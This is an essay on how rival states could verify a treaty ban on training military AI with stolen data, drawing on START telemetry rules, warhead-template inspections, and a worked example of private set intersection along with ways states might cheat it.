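*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an early American proposal for inspections at any missile site at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They then proposed a much more limited system, a sensor at one factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system, and they accepted that risk.

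The sensor still led to disputes. In March 1990, the Soviets at Votkinsk wanted a missile to leave without a scan. The American commander asked them to open the canister instead, according to *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, an inspector's account in The Moscow Times. The inspectors could see three stages by flashlight, which suggested an SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. Inspectors couldn't settle a dispute about a training set this way, because nobody can tell by looking at a disk whether it holds stolen files.

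### Missile test data with the warhead left out

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is a closer precedent, because the parties exchanged data. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts telemetry, which is measurements of its performance. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that a listener can use telemetry to work out how much the missile can carry, how long its fuel burned and how many times it manoeuvred to release warheads. START limited warheads and carrying capacity, so each side needed these figures.

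An earlier treaty, SALT II, had banned the encryption of telemetry when it would impede verification, but it left the testing country to decide when that was. START banned almost all encryption and listed the exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* describes the main rules:

- The testing country had to hand over tapes of each flight within 50 days, with a guide to the format of the data.
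- It had to identify the measurements that showed the missile's acceleration and the timing of warhead releases, but could leave other measurements unexplained.
- It could encrypt data on at most two test flights a year of one existing type of missile, and only data about the front section after it had separated from the rest. Retired types were exempt from the limit of two.

The parties could therefore hide much about their warheads but nothing about how the stages worked. They also agreed not to publish each other's data, in an annex reproduced in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

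Each side could trust the other's tapes because it could compare them with what its own antennas had recorded. During part of re-entry, hot gas around a warhead blocks radio signals, so the treaty required the missile, where possible, to broadcast some of the data from that period afterwards. The other side could then test whether that part of the tape was genuine too.

A training run broadcasts no signal that a rival could record, so a rival that received a copy of the training data would have nothing of its own to compare it with. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would be the nearest substitute, because it would send hashes out of the building at about the time the data entered.

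Telemetry also shows how an equal rule can expose one side more than the other. During negotiations for New START, signed in 2010, Russia objected to sharing telemetry because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. They agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year. The treaty did not limit missiles' carrying capacity, so the United States no longer needed the data to verify compliance. An exchange of training records might similarly favour whichever state had less new work to reveal.

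### A warhead and its template

Researchers have also looked for ways to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. One method starts with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A detector records its radiation and stores the reading as a template. Inspectors later place another object in front of the detector, and a computer compares the new reading with the template. These detailed readings could reveal the design, so the detector and computer sit behind an information barrier, a sealed system that shows only a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch.

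The owner of the warhead fears that the box secretly stores the readings, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. The inspectors also need to know that the template came from a real warhead. No treaty has yet relied on a system like this.

Governments have let inspectors do the simpler task of confirming that an object is not nuclear. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors under START and New START used neutron detectors developed for the INF Treaty to check objects that their owner had declared non-nuclear. Under START, either the inspectors or their escorts could find a set of these detectors inoperable, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol*.

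In March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) tested a similar check with the Swiss armed forces at a former military site. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes the scenario, in which a treaty required states to remove all nuclear weapons from storage at certain bases. The instruments gave as little output as possible. They displayed no detailed radiation spectra and stored no data, according to *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023).

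Inspections to confirm that nuclear material is absent are the closest match to checking a claim that data was excluded from training. They work because nuclear material gives off radiation that a detector can pick up, unless someone has shielded it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable physical measurement.

### Turning a secret archive into a template

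For a dataset, the template could be a set of fingerprints of the protected files. Software behind an information barrier would compare them with the rival's training data and report only whether it found a match.

In a warhead inspection, the template and the object both belong to the inspected state, so only that state risks revealing secrets to the box that compares them. In a data inspection, however, both sides could lose secrets, because the template belongs to the Verifier and the training data to the Prover. They could make the comparison in a building full of computers that both trust. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common while hiding everything else on them, would let them do it without such a building.

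Suppose the Verifier has three secret files and the Prover trained on three files, one of which it stole from the Verifier:

1. Both sides use the same public hash function to turn each file into a number.
2. The Verifier picks a secret number, 3. It raises each of its file numbers to the power of 3, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The Prover does the same with its own secret number, 7.
3. The Verifier sends its scrambled list to the Prover. The Prover scrambles it again with 7, shuffles it and returns it, along with the Prover's own scrambled list.
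4. The Verifier scrambles the Prover's list again with 3 and compares the two results.

| | Verifier's files | Prover's files |
|---|---|---|
| File numbers | 5, 12, 30 | 12, 18, 67 |
| After the owner's scrambling | 24, 11, 33 | 38, 48, 26 |
| After both scramblings | 16, 29, 96 | 29, 98, 2 |

The stolen file has the number 12 on both lists. It ends up as 29 on both, because the order of the scramblings makes no difference:

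(12³)⁷ = (12⁷)³ = 12²¹, which leaves a remainder of 29.

The Verifier learns that one file matched but not which one, because the Prover shuffled the list. The Prover learns only how many files the Verifier submitted. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can feasibly work out the other's secret number. This method improves on exchanging ordinary hashes, which anyone can test against guesses.

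Researchers have proposed private set intersection for removing duplicate text when several organisations train a language model together, and companies already use related methods to check customers' passwords against lists of stolen ones. In both cases, everyone benefits from submitting an honest list, whereas a state that had trained on stolen files would not.

### How the two sides could cheat

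The method compares only the lists that the two sides enter, so a Prover could leave out the stolen files and the Verifier would find no match. The Prover's list would therefore have to come from a complete training record that inspectors had already checked by replay.

The Verifier could cheat by submitting guesses about the Prover's secrets in place of its own files. Suppose the Prover's training data includes a log with the entry "Base 7: 42 launchers ready". The Verifier could submit 100 versions of this sentence, one for each number from 1 to 100. A match would confirm that the log contains such an entry. By resubmitting half of the remaining versions each time, the Verifier could find the right number in at most seven more searches.

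Reporting matches only above some threshold would not solve this. If the threshold were 1,000 matches, the Verifier could submit 999 passages from popular web pages that are almost certainly in the training data, plus one guess. A positive result would then show that the guess was right. To prevent this, a third party trusted with the secrets would have to confirm that the submitted files came from a protected archive. Strict limits on the number of searches would at least slow the Verifier down.

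Guessable records can also make an honest Prover look guilty. Two armies may both have repair logs with the sentence "No faults found", so the parties would have to exclude short and common passages. The comparison would also miss reworded text, just as an ordinary hash search does.

Two governments could afford to compare fingerprints even for a very large training set. Suppose a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the Prover makes a 32-byte fingerprint of the passage starting at each token. The list would fill 320 terabytes. If one processor core can scramble 20,000 fingerprints a second, 10,000 cores would need about 14 hours for each of the two scramblings. With one fingerprint for each of 10 billion documents, the same cores would need less than a minute, but any edit to a stolen document would then hide it. The fine-tuning data for a military model would usually be far smaller.

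### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for why states so rarely agree to inspections. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and the other can monitor it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and attack or build up its own forces (the security requirement). If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

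In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This result supports using information barriers and private set intersection, provided that they reveal as little as their designers intend.

The historical evidence mostly concerns secrets that were in the same place as the weapons. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The security office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could have helped his enemies overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it still had something to hide. In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. Limits on battleships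 were easier to agree because spies could see the ships under construction.

Almost everything kept with the training records for nuclear command systems is secret. An inspector who checked a warning model's training set might learn the alert thresholds or which radars were out of service. Modest evidence may be enough for a ban on training with a state's own data, so a declaration without inspections might provide it without exposing these secrets. A ban on training with the rival's data would require much more transparency, and the records would be kept with the state's most sensitive intelligence. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Iraq's case is also a reason not to treat a refusal of inspections as proof of guilt.

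Personal data is more varied. Hospitals, universities and companies usually hold the medical and genetic records used for research, and inspectors would see fewer military secrets there. Intelligence agencies hold intercepted calls, and even a count of matches could reveal that a network had been tapped.

Private set intersection would also require each state to list its own residents' records. The American government has no single file of everyone's medical history, so hospitals would have to make the fingerprints. Names and phone numbers would be poor choices for the list because they appear in many lawful datasets.

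*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more optimistic about secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties have no known major failures. Baker concludes that secrecy concerns about AI would be manageable if researchers developed inspection methods that protect private information. However, this conclusion applies to training on large numbers of specialised chips, not to a brief fine-tuning run on stolen files. Baker also notes that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones, which suggests starting with data less sensitive than launch records.

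A neutral inspectorate could hold both sides' secrets and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman point out that each state would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out the other's spies. There is little precedent for such an arrangement between two rivals. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, 95 per cent of inspection arrangements between two states relied on the states' own inspectors.

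### Whether rivals want restraint at all

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

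Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. An AI system that detects violations can also infer other things from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. The inspected state therefore reveals less, so the other side has more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Repeated searches with private set intersection could have this effect. If the number of matches jumped from 0 to 40,000 between March and April, the Verifier would learn roughly when the Prover began using a stolen archive. The jump would be good evidence of a violation, but its timing could also help the Verifier find the spy who stole the archive.

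Daley's more basic objection, which no technical method removes, is that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." A state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival even a warning of what it is doing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is even more sceptical. It doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical, and says Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

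Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They also warn about rules that a state can break by accident. Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War, but that restraint collapsed after German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. A treaty on training data could collapse in a similar way if a filter left some of a rival's medical records in a training set and the treaty had no procedure for reporting mistakes.

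### After New START

The treaties behind these precedents are no longer in force. START expired in December 2009, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The three-power declaration in Shenzhen that November did not replace the treaty's limits.

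The United States and Russia have also lost a working routine. In New START's first 11 months, they exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections. Negotiators of a US-Russian agreement on training data could have built on those channels. China was not a party to the INF Treaty, START or New START, so American and Chinese negotiators would have even less experience to draw on.

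But political conditions can change quickly. Jane Vaynman argues in her new book that uncertainty from new leaders or unrest at home can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Technical work can begin before rivals are ready to agree. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley recommends much shorter rounds of joint testing.

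American and Chinese engineers could first test private set intersection without using any secret data. Each side could train a small model on public text, with a few hundred agreed documents standing in for a stolen archive. One team would try to hide those documents from the search, and the other would try to use the search to learn what else was in the training set.
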